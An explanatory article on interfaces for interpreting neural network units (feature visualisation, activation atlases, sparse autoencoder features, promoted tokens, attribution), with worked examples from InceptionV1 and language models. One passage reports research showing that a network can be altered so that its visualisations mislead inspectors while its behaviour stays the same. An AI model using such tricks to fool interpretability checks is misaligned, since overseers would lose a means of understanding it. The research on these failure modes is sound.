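# Single-example and many-example interfaces for explaining neural network representations

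## What these interfaces show and how many examples they use

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through several layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of unlabelled numbers. To learn what these numbers represent, researchers build visual interfaces that connect them to something a person can recognise, usually images or passages of text. Some interfaces show one image that a computer has synthesised from scratch. Others show a single photograph broken into parts, a handful of examples from a dataset, or a map that summarises a million examples. The number of examples an interface draws on and the number of items it displays both affect what viewers can learn from it and what they are likely to get wrong.

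### One photograph inside InceptionV1

Many of these interfaces were first built for one image classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its design. The network won the classification task in that year's ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Following one photograph through the network, such as a picture of a Labrador retriever, introduces most of the vocabulary.

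The photograph enters InceptionV1 as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer runs the same set of detectors at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) treats a layer's output as a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for position in the photograph and the third for the list of detectors. At the layer mixed4c, about halfway through the network, the block measures 14 × 14 × 512.

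Each of the 100,352 numbers in that block is an activation, the output of one neuron for this photograph. The 512 numbers at one position form an activation vector, which summarizes what the layer has computed about that patch of the picture. (Some writers use "activation vector" for a list of all the activations in a layer.) The block can also be divided into 512 channels, each holding the 196 activations that one detector produces across the photograph. A detector for floppy ears will have high values where the Labrador's ears are and low ones elsewhere. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found several such detectors in InceptionV1. These seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to.

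After mixed4c, the grid of positions shrinks to 7 × 7 and the number of channels grows to 1,024. The network then averages over the positions and computes one score for each of the 1,000 classes. For a single photograph, the nine main blocks in Szegedy and colleagues' table of layers produce over 1.2 million activations in total. Nobody can read that many numbers, so every interface picks out some part to explain. Such a part is called a unit, and it can be a neuron, a channel, or one of the learned features described below.

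A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token, where InceptionV1 produces one per patch. Neuronpedia is a website with pages on individual units in language models. One page lists short passages, each with the token on which the unit fired and the size of the activation. The tokens range from "programs" at 3.20, "traps" at 3.17 and "accounts" at 3.14 down to "levels" at 2.22. All are plural nouns, so a reader can guess that the unit detects those. The passages are also useful because a token's vector carries information from the text before it. The same word can therefore produce different activations in different sentences.

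### Units with several meanings

The guess is harder when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example, a neuron that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known property in common. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a similar case in InceptionV1, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and cars. Language models have such units too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites work by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Polysemantic units are one reason the number of examples matters. A viewer who gets a single image for unit 55 may see one of its meanings, or a blend, and cannot tell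 that there are others.

Besides showing more examples, researchers can look for units that are more meaningful than single neurons. Any weighted combination of neurons is a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, and single neurons are not necessarily the most meaningful directions. The early evidence was mixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert cite one study that found random directions as meaningful as single neurons and a later one that found neurons interpretable more often. In their own experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

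A sparse autoencoder searches for good directions automatically. It is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors from the network under study. For each activation vector *h* it finds an approximation of the form

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction fixed after training, and each *f* is a number that depends on *h*. Training brings the sum close to *h* while keeping nearly all the *f* values at zero, so only a few directions describe any one vector. Each direction, together with its *f*, is a feature, and *f* is the feature's activation. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), which examines a language model that makes forecasts from news articles, each direction has 3,584 coordinates.

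The autoencoder that OpenAI trained for one layer of the small version of GPT-2 has 32,768 features, and Neuronpedia labels one of them "dimensions and properties of images". Another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote that label, so it is a hypothesis that may be wrong or too narrow. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but people still have to work out what each one means from examples.

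### Content, presentation and substrate

By 2018 researchers had many ways to visualise units, but they mostly studied each in isolation. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed a grammar for combining them, which describes each element of an interface by its content, presentation and substrate. The content is the quantity shown, such as activations or attributions, which estimate how much a part of the network contributed to an output. They used a simple estimate that multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which raising it would raise the output. The presentation is the form in which the quantity appears, such as a synthesised image, a heat map or an ordinary chart. The substrate is how the interface divides a layer, which may be into single neurons, positions, channels, or groups that an algorithm finds. Operations such as filtering can then narrow the content or move it from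 one substrate to another.

One interface helps a viewer see why a network preferred one class to another for a given photograph. It filters the channels of the layer mixed4d by their attribution to the two classes, keeping only those that matter for the choice. Each remaining channel appears as a synthesised image of what excites it, and when the viewer points at one, a heat map shows where in the photograph that channel was active. Another interface could keep the rest of this design but replace the synthesised images with photographs from a dataset.

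The grammar doesn't specify how many examples an interface should use, and nearly all the designs in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" start from one photograph. Near the end, the article suggests dataset examples as a further substrate. An interface might then show which training images did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, or to make those detectors raise the score for "Labrador retriever". This was a proposal in 2018, and the article describes its own interfaces as speculative.

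### Examples used and items displayed

Two numbers are easy to confuse here: how many data examples go into an interface, and how many items come out on the screen. A data example is a real image or text from a dataset. Feature visualisation uses none. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly excites the chosen unit, and the viewer gets one picture. (The training data still leave a trace. The network learned from them, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also measured how colours vary together in the training set to help the optimisation along.)

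By contrast, a list of top-activating examples, the inputs on which a unit's activation is highest, shows the viewer a few passages that a program found by searching a large collection. The page for the GPT-2 feature above draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3.1 million tokens. A page for a unit in one of Google's Gemma models, also on Neuronpedia, draws on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. Most of what a search finds is not shown. For example, Neuronpedia gives an activation density of 0.056 per cent for a feature that pushes its model's output towards words such as "mesh" and "grid". Over the 36,864 prompts behind that page, the feature would have fired on about 2,600 tokens.

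Activation atlases use even more examples and display far more items. The atlases of InceptionV1 draw on a million photographs. A program arranges activation vectors from these photographs on a flat map, divides the map into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell, and synthesises one icon from each average. As *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) notes, a grid with *g* cells on each side gives at most *g*² icons. The interactive version published in the online journal Distill offers grids from 20 × 20 to 320 × 320, so the same photographs yield at most 400 icons in the coarsest view and at most 102,400 in the finest.

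t-SNE and UMAP are algorithms that place similar vectors near each other on a page. Plots made with them show one point per vector, without averaging. *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring clusters of activation vectors and the links between them, includes such plots for 300,000 vectors. When a viewer selects a cluster, TopoAct shows up to 15 synthesised images for individual vectors and one for the cluster's average.

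| Interface | Data examples used | Items displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation of one unit | None | One synthesised image, or a few variants |
| Activation grid for one photograph | One | One icon per position (196 at mixed4c) |
| Top-activating examples for a language-model unit | 24,576 to 238,145 prompts on the Neuronpedia pages above | A short list of passages |
| t-SNE or UMAP plot | As many as the plot covers (300,000 in *TopoAct*) | One point per activation vector |
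| Activation atlas | One million photographs | Up to 400 icons on the coarsest grid, up to 102,400 on the finest |

The counts depend on how an example is defined. An activation grid uses all 196 activation vectors that a photograph gives at mixed4c, whereas an atlas uses a single vector from each photograph. Some interfaces also combine one example with many. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* has a map of autoencoder features that uses no article's activations, but overlays on the map show how strongly the features respond to one article, relative to their average response over all the articles from 2019.

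### What one example leaves out and what many examples lose

A single input allows the closest inspection. For the Labrador, a viewer can see which detectors responded, where in the picture, how strongly, and with what estimated effect on the result. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong et al., 2019) introduced the atlas to show what this inspection leaves out. It argues that neurons rarely work alone, so pictures of single neurons don't show the combinations that matter, which are the activation vectors that real inputs produce. But the vectors from one photograph show only how the network handles that photograph, much as "inspecting one tree at a time" does not produce a map of a forest. Going through millions of photographs one by one does not help much either, because people are bad at comparing long runs of unorganised examples, which is also why they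 use a histogram for a million numbers.

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) similarly criticizes diagrams that follow one image through a network for giving little sense of how different examples, classes or layers relate to each other. The chosen input may also be unusual. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* warns that its one-article example does not establish how representative the pattern is across the news sample. Even the way an interface divides a layer may fit only one input. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues grouped neurons to simplify their displays, but had to recompute the groups for each image.

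Using many inputs means selecting, averaging or flattening them, and each of these steps loses information. To select inputs for the atlas, Carter and colleagues drew photographs at random from ImageNet's training set and took one randomly placed vector from each, avoiding the edges. That keeps about half a per cent of the vectors those photographs produce at mixed4c. The loss is probably tolerable for common patterns, since they found that 100,000 vectors were often enough. Patterns that no photograph in the sample evokes cannot appear, however large the sample is. A list of top-activating examples has a different bias, because it keeps only the strongest activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that a search through a dataset can also show what excites a unit weakly or moderately.

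Averaging makes a large sample readable but removes its variety. A million vectors spread over 400 cells average at least 2,500 per occupied cell, while the finest grid averages about ten per cell if the vectors fill it evenly. If a cell contains two unlike groups, the icon for their average may resemble neither. Carter and colleagues compare choosing a grid to choosing the bin size in a histogram and say that a wrong choice can hide important features. *TopoAct* partly guards against this by showing images of individual vectors next to the image of the average, so that a viewer can see whether they look alike.

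Flattening reduces the 512 numbers of a mixed4c vector to two coordinates. Carter and colleagues trace a path across their atlas from water over beaches to rocky cliffs, and it looks like a gradual change in what the network represents. They caution that although the path is smooth on the flat map, they do not know how it behaves in the original space. The map also does not show how neurons combine. A few hundred neurons can combine into an enormous number of activation vectors, but the atlas shows only the combinations that occurred in the sample and does not indicate what a new one would look like.

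## Explaining a unit without data examples

An activation atlas can show only the activations that its photographs produced. Feature visualisation avoids this limit by generating an input that activates a chosen unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare this to the 1950s experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which images to try, but with an artificial network, the gradient shows how to change the image to increase the unit's activation.

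### Following the gradient

Write *a*(*x*) for the activation of the chosen unit on an image *x*. The aim is to find

*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*),

the image on which the activation is highest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this problem in 2009 as activation maximisation. For InceptionV1, *x* is a list of about 150,000 colour values, and the gradient ∂*a*/∂*x* has one entry for each of them, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. The computer starts from random noise, *x*₀, and takes many small steps:

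*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *ε* · ∂*a*/∂*x*ₜ

Researchers choose the step size *ε* by trial and error. The process stops after a set number of steps or once the activation is high enough. Training a network uses almost the same procedure, but changes the network's weights instead of the input.

The choice of *a* determines what the picture explains. If *a* is the activation of one neuron, at one position in the 14 × 14 grid of mixed4c, the pattern appears only in the part of the image that affects that neuron. If *a* is the sum of a whole channel's activations, the pattern tends to repeat across the picture. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses channels. The method also works for a direction, including one from a sparse autoencoder, because *a* can be a weighted sum of activations, which also has a gradient.

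An image for a class such as "Labrador retriever" can be optimised to raise either the score that the network computes for the class or the probability that it derives from all 1,000 scores. The probability can rise just because the other scores fall, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking pictures from the score. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" score probably also excites the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and perhaps excites it more. Such an image may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

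The recipe fails when followed literally. The survey shows an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks to a person like coloured static. One reason is the size of the search space, which consists almost entirely of images that look like nothing. Training on photographs does little to control how a network responds to such images. The network's design also contributes, because some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which gives some pixels larger gradients than others in a checkerboard pattern during the backward calculation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation but do not claim to understand the noise fully. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to change the network's answer completely, for instance from "school bus"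 to "ostrich".

### What regularisation adds

To get a readable picture, researchers change the objective to

*x*\* = arg max [ *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) ],

where *R* is large for images that look unnatural and *λ* sets how much this counts. Other techniques have a similar effect without an explicit *R*. All of them build in some assumption about images that did not come from the unit under study, so a viewer needs to know which one was used.

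Frequency penalties favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. A program can penalise the differences between neighbours (total variation) or blur the image a little at every step. Both methods suppress static, but also sharp edges and fine textures that the unit may detect. A filter that blurs everything except strong edges helps somewhat.

Transformation robustness assumes that a small shift or rotation of the image should not much change a unit's response. Before each step, the program randomly moves, rotates or rescales the image, then computes the gradient from the altered copy. Noise that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place is then no longer useful. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560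 steps. The assumption is harmless for a unit that detects dogs' ears, but less so for one that distinguishes small differences in angle.

The Fourier parameterisation changes the search itself. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to pixel-sized ripples. The computer adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy, which makes the broad layout easy to change and fine ripples slow to build up. The method draws on an outside fact, that most of the energy in natural images lies in the broad waves. In principle the best images remain the same, but there are many local peaks, and the parameterisation affects which one the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert leave open whether the technique merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

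Learned priors add the most information from outside the network under study. In one method the survey describes, researchers train a generator *G*, a network that turns a code *h* of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. They then search for the code that maximises the unit's activation, *a*(*G*(*h*)), so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The images look far more natural than those from the other methods, but it is unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which reflect the generator. In this case, the results resembled the nine real images that excited each unit most. *DEXTER* (2025) uses an even stronger prior. It searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that excite the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the prompt an information bottleneck in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic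 Interpretability*. If a neuron responds to a texture that nobody can put into words, it will be hard to find a prompt that produces that texture.

### Causes and correlates

Despite these difficulties, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's main reason for synthesising images when photographs are plentiful is that optimisation separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the causes. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show birds on branches, a viewer can't tell whether the unit detects the bird, the branch or both. Optimisation starts from noise and changes it only in ways that raise the activation. If branches don't affect the activation, the gradient doesn't push the image towards including one.

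One can also use the method to study questions for which there are no photographs. For example, one can optimise an image for two units at once, or find out how an image would have to change for a second unit to fire. When the same researchers added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic", they got a black-and-white mosaic.

The argument is sound, but only in a narrow sense of "cause". The static that excites the bell pepper unit does cause it to fire, but static isn't what makes the unit fire on photographs. Regularisation is supposed to remove such causes, but the more it relies on real images, the more it can bring back features that merely tend to appear with the cause. A generator trained on photographs of birds, for example, may add a branch because birds usually appear with branches. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations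 but produces images with less connection to real use, while strong regularisation produces realistic images that may mislead in the same way as photographs.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue that correlated features can appear even in pictures made by ordinary activation maximisation, because nothing in the objective discourages them. They give the example of a unit for an animal's facial feature, whose picture may include grass because animals in the training photographs often stand on it. If the grass has no effect on the unit, it must come from the regulariser or from chance. But it may have a small effect that the network learned from those photographs, in which case a viewer who dismisses the grass as an artefact would miss a real dependence.

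### One image, one facet

Even an accurate image may show only one of the things that excite a unit. Restarting the search from different noise rarely reveals the others, because it usually produces a similar image.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a table *G*, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is

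*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of *i*) × (activation of *j*),

summed over all positions in a layer. The table records which detectors are active together but not where, and it comes from work on copying artistic styles. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images, so it is highest when the images use different combinations of detectors. The computer maximises this term along with the activations.

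The simple visualisation of unit 143 in layer mixed4a has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one curves upwards, which suggests that the unit mainly detects the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirm this, and one that activates the unit shows a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For unit 55 of mixed4e, the polysemantic unit mentioned earlier, the diverse images show all three of its subjects. No single refined guess about what the unit detects covers all three, and the researchers took such cases to suggest that neurons may be the wrong things to explain.

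Because the diversity term pushes the images to differ, it can add irrelevant details, such as eyes. It can also separate the images in unnatural ways. For example, a unit in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball, but the optimised images don't divide neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) had earlier tried to obtain such a division from data. For a class unit, they recorded a late layer's activation vector for each of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions, partly with t-SNE, and grouped them into ten clusters. In each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started the optimisation from this blurry average instead of from noise. The "grocery store" unit gave images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront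 seen from the car park. The "bell pepper" unit gave images of red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. The network labelled some of the grocery store images "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" only second, which is reasonable given what the images show.

They applied the same method to hidden units, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excited each unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and from the third layer on the facets became increasingly varied. One visualization of a sixth-layer unit looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that excited this unit most also included whales and sharks, so it may detect "something underwater". The researchers could not tell whether the unit really combines these things or their clusters were too coarse.

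This method begins with photographs, so it gives up the independence from data that made synthesis attractive. It can also miss facets. Starting from pictures of stuffed peppers, the optimisation produced whole ones, perhaps because the unit ignores stuffing or because whole peppers are so common that the search drifts towards them. In another case, it produced a yellow dog whether it started from a white photocopier or a truck. A facet's absence is therefore only weak evidence that the unit lacks it. The user also sets the number of facets, and neither method determines how many there really are.

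### Does the network treat these images like photographs?

Even a varied set of clear visualisations could be misleading if the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They used units in the last layer, where each unit is known to stand for one class. They reasoned that if the visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

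For each layer they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They rescaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two from different classes. In about the first two thirds of the network, visualisations scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of the same class. In these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to the synthetic cat as to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

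Early layers should respond differently to a visualisation than to a natural image, because a visualisation has no ordinary background and its colours and textures are odd. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but the mismatch extends into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where the network should respond to a useful picture of a cat much as it does to a natural image of one. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That is a strong conclusion from one visualisation method, one network and one layer of target units. It applies less clearly to a hidden unit halfway through the network, because the responses have fewer layers in which to diverge. Still, anyone who takes such a picture at face value now needs to justify doing so.

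*CoSy* (2024) compares how class units in several networks respond to photographs and to realistic generated pictures of the same 50 classes. The activations largely overlap, so being synthetic does not seem to be the problem in itself. The test covered only the final units, though, and the pictures were not optimised to excite anything. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which alters a photograph towards a chosen feature, tests whether its pictures depend on what the network learned. As the paper replaces the weights of more and more layers with random ones, a photograph of a junco, a small bird, stops changing towards the intended class and eventually stops changing at all. Passing this kind of test is a minimal requirement, though some earlier explanation methods fail it.

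Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can modify it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then examine theoretically when misleading visualisations can be ruled out. They suppose that optimisation works perfectly and gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values, and ask how well the viewer can predict the activation on a new image.

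A viewer can always guess the midpoint between the unit's minimum and maximum activations, and the error will never be more than half the range. By the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for networks trained in the usual way. Whatever the viewer's method, there is another network with exactly the same visualisation for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. The viewer can't even be sure whether the new activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

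A toy example makes this less surprising. Take a unit with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, that computes 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*. Its maximum is 1, at the input (1, 1), and its minimum is 0, at (0, 0). A second unit that computes 0.1*x* + 0.9*y* has the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs. But on the input (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The extremes show that both inputs matter, but not how much each one matters. A network has far more than two inputs and is not a simple weighted sum, which leaves much more room for such differences.

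Guarantees exist for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input. A viewer who knows that the function changes slowly enough everywhere can also tell which extreme a new activation is nearer to. Units in InceptionV1 don't resemble any of these cases.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible images, including static. A person who sees a floppy ear in a visualisation and predicts that the unit will fire on a Labrador is relying on background knowledge, such as that trained detectors tend to treat similar photographs similarly. The theorem shows that the picture alone doesn't prove such a prediction, but it doesn't show that these predictions usually fail. Measuring how often they succeed requires experiments with people. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, always combining it with other methods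 such as dataset samples, and running their similarity test on any new technique.

### Larger networks and vision transformers

The standard recipe dates from the time of InceptionV1 and works poorly on many later networks, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, traced the problem to high-frequency patterns. They averaged the frequency content of visualisations for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. Visualisations of older networks did not show this excess.

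MACO takes the Fourier idea further. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO fixes each wave's magnitude at its average across the ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Since fine ripples can't grow stronger than this average, the method needs no penalty *R* and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

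Fel and colleagues tested class visualisations made from a vision transformer on six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned 48 to 84 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 25 to 62 per cent of those made with the older Fourier method. In another experiment, removing the cropping and noise raised the target class's score from about 5 to nearly 12 but made the images look much less like photographs. Researchers therefore have to choose between the image that activates a unit most and one that a person can read. Fel and colleagues also caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

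In *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues optimise an image to roughly match the distribution of activations in real reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The references are either random members of a class or the image patches that excite a hidden unit most. For each channel in a few chosen layers, the method sorts both sets of activations and pulls each of the image's values towards the reference value of the same rank. A picture with twenty dog heads would produce too many high values in the dog-head channel, so the method discourages the repeated fragments that spoil many visualisations. It can also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, to keep out irrelevant content such as background grass.

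They measured how often the network under study recognised the class in a visualisation, and how often CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, did so. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations.

| Method | ResNet50: recognised by the network itself | ResNet50: recognised by CLIP | ViT-L-32: recognised by the network itself | ViT-L-32: recognised by CLIP |
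|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 7% | 17% | 10% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 25% | 18% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | not applicable | not applicable |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 67% | 90% | 56% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% | – | 66% |

ViT-L-32 is a large vision transformer. The MACO figures are far lower than those its inventors report, but the two groups used different networks, image sizes and measures, and each was testing its own method. CLIP gives the fairer comparison because no method optimised for it. People also did better with the newer method in both groups' user studies.

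*VITAL* bears directly on the objection from Geirhos and colleagues because it makes the network's intermediate layers respond to the synthetic image as they do to photographs. For the same reason, a good score on their similarity test would mean less for *VITAL* than for a method not designed to produce that similarity. *VITAL* also relies on reference photographs, so it no longer explains a unit without data. The synthetic image is closer to a summary of what the network detects in those photographs.

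*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produces natural-looking pictures without a generator or reference photographs. It builds an image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and optimises all the layers at once until CLIP's vector for the image matches its vector for a caption. With random shifts and a little noise, 100 steps are enough. Fort and Whitaker wanted to make pictures, not explain units, and these goals can conflict. CLIP responds to writing, so the optimisation tends to spell out the caption in the image. They prevent this by steering the image away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", although the writing would be a finding for someone who wants to know what CLIP has learned.

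The most recent methods return to learned priors. Zhou and colleagues argue that a feature's explanation should be a whole distribution of images instead of one peak. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image in the natural world and *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation, they draw samples from

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*β s*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With *β* = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and as *β* grows, images that excite the feature become more likely. They prove that no other distribution with the same average activation stays closer to natural images, in the sense of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This is an attractive way to state the trade-off between realism and activation, and several samples can show several facets. But nobody knows *p*(*x*) exactly, so a diffusion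 model has to stand in for it, and the old question of what came from the prior returns.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies optimisation to features inside image generators. It strengthens a feature while the generator produces a picture, then starts from that picture and optimises to raise the feature's activation further. As with the averaged peppers, some of what the result shows about the feature comes from the starting picture.

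### Optimised text

The same idea should work for a language model. The method would start with random tokens and change them until a chosen unit fires strongly. But tokens are discrete, which makes them hard to optimise. A pixel can become one per cent redder, but there is no token one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". Zhou and colleagues consider images harder to interpret than text because images have no ready-made parts like tokens, but images are easier to optimise.

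A language model converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, and then applies differentiable operations, so gradient ascent can search for embeddings that activate a unit. The resulting vectors may activate the unit very strongly, but they generally lie between the embeddings of real tokens and so don't correspond to any text. Rounding each vector to the nearest token makes the result readable but often removes most of the activation.

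Trying every text is out of the question. The vocabulary of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ passages of ten tokens. A common compromise uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If *g* is the gradient at one position, then swapping the token there changes the activation by approximately

(*e*ₙₑw − *e*ₒₗd) · *g*,

where the two *e*'s are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. One backward calculation thus gives a rough estimate for all 500,000 or so single-token swaps in a ten-token passage. The program runs the most promising swaps through the model, keeps the best and repeats. The estimate is crude, because a swap is a large jump and the gradient describes only small steps, so the search can easily get stuck.

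Without a regulariser, such a search tends to produce strings of unrelated word fragments. The usual regulariser is a language model's estimate of how probable the text is, which makes the passages more fluent but also favours common phrases, whether or not they relate to the unit. Optimised text therefore involves the same compromise as optimised images, and the search is harder.

### Reading promoted tokens from the weights

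For units in language models there is a much cheaper way to do without examples, which looks at what a unit does instead of what excites it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token. After the last layer, the model compares this vector with an output vector *u* for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product is that token's score as the next token. A feature with direction *d* and activation *f* contributes *f d* to the running vector. If nothing changes this contribution on the way, it raises the score of a token by

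*f* × (*u* · *d*).

Computing *u* · *d* for the whole vocabulary takes one matrix multiplication. Sorting the results shows which tokens the feature promotes most, such as "mesh" and "grid" for one feature on Neuronpedia, and which it suppresses most. If *u* · *d* is 0.2 for "mesh" and the feature's activation is 5, the score of "mesh" rises by 1, which multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by about 2.7.

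This calculation needs no text and no search, and it gives the same answer every time, although finding the direction of a sparse autoencoder's feature did take a great deal of text. The formula covers only the direct path to the output. Later layers also read the running vector and may strengthen, reverse or cancel the feature's contribution, and the model rescales the vector before computing the scores. The list is therefore most reliable for features near the end of the network. An early feature, such as one that marks the start of a quotation, may affect the output only through later layers, and its list may then look like random words.

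A clear list of promoted tokens can also suggest the wrong explanation. A feature that promotes "mesh" and "grid" might activate on discussions of fencing, on computer graphics or on the word "wire", and the output layer's weights don't show which. A description based on a unit's outputs and one based on the examples that activate it can both be right and still have little in common.

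## Views of a single input

A list of promoted tokens shows what a unit could do in any text, but not whether the unit was active in a particular sentence or made any difference there. To find that out, a researcher has to run the network on that sentence and look at the activations.

### Positions and channels in one photograph

Take an invented layer with only four positions and three channels. The photograph shows a dog's head in front of a lawn.

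| Position | Floppy ear | Fine texture | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A semantic dictionary, introduced in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, pairs each activation with a synthesised icon of what excites that channel, and sorts the pairs from largest activation to smallest. At the bottom left of one image, for example, a grass icon comes first with an activation of 3, followed by ear and texture icons with 2 each. The article uses icons rather than words because words lose detail. Most people would recognise the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, but English has no short name for it.

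A real row at mixed4c is a long list of 512 entries. An activation grid replaces the row with one icon, synthesised to match the combination of activations, and places it where the patch was in the photograph. The icon at the top left looks something like a furry ear. The grid covers the whole photograph but doesn't show which channels contributed. It can also hide how strong the activations were, since rows such as (6, 3, 0) and (4, 2, 0) point in the same direction and their icons would look nearly the same. One version of the grid therefore scales each icon's area by the length of its vector, which is 6.7 for the first row and 4.5 for the second.

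Neither view shows what mattered for the network's answer, so an interface needs attribution to show this. Suppose that, at every position, the "Labrador retriever" score changes by 0.5 for each unit of ear activation, 0.1 for each unit of texture and −0.2 for each unit of grass. Multiplying each activation by its rate gives twelve attributions. Adding them along the rows gives the attribution to each position (3.3, 2.2, 0.6 and −1.0), and adding them down the columns gives the attribution to each channel (6.0 for ears, 0.9 for texture and −1.8 for grass). Both sets total 5.1. The row totals can colour a heat map, and the column totals can rank the icons. But the row totals don't show that ears made the top left important, and the column totals don't show where the ears were.

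In a real network, the rates come from the gradient and usually vary with position. They give exact contributions only where the rest of the network is linear, as it is between InceptionV1's last main layer, mixed5b, and the class scores. Elsewhere they can mislead. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two activations, 4 and 2. Slightly increasing the 2 raises the score, while increasing the 4 has no effect, so the 2 gets all the credit even though removing either activation would bring the score to zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges such doubts but considers attribution between adjacent layers well founded.

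### Grouping what occurs together

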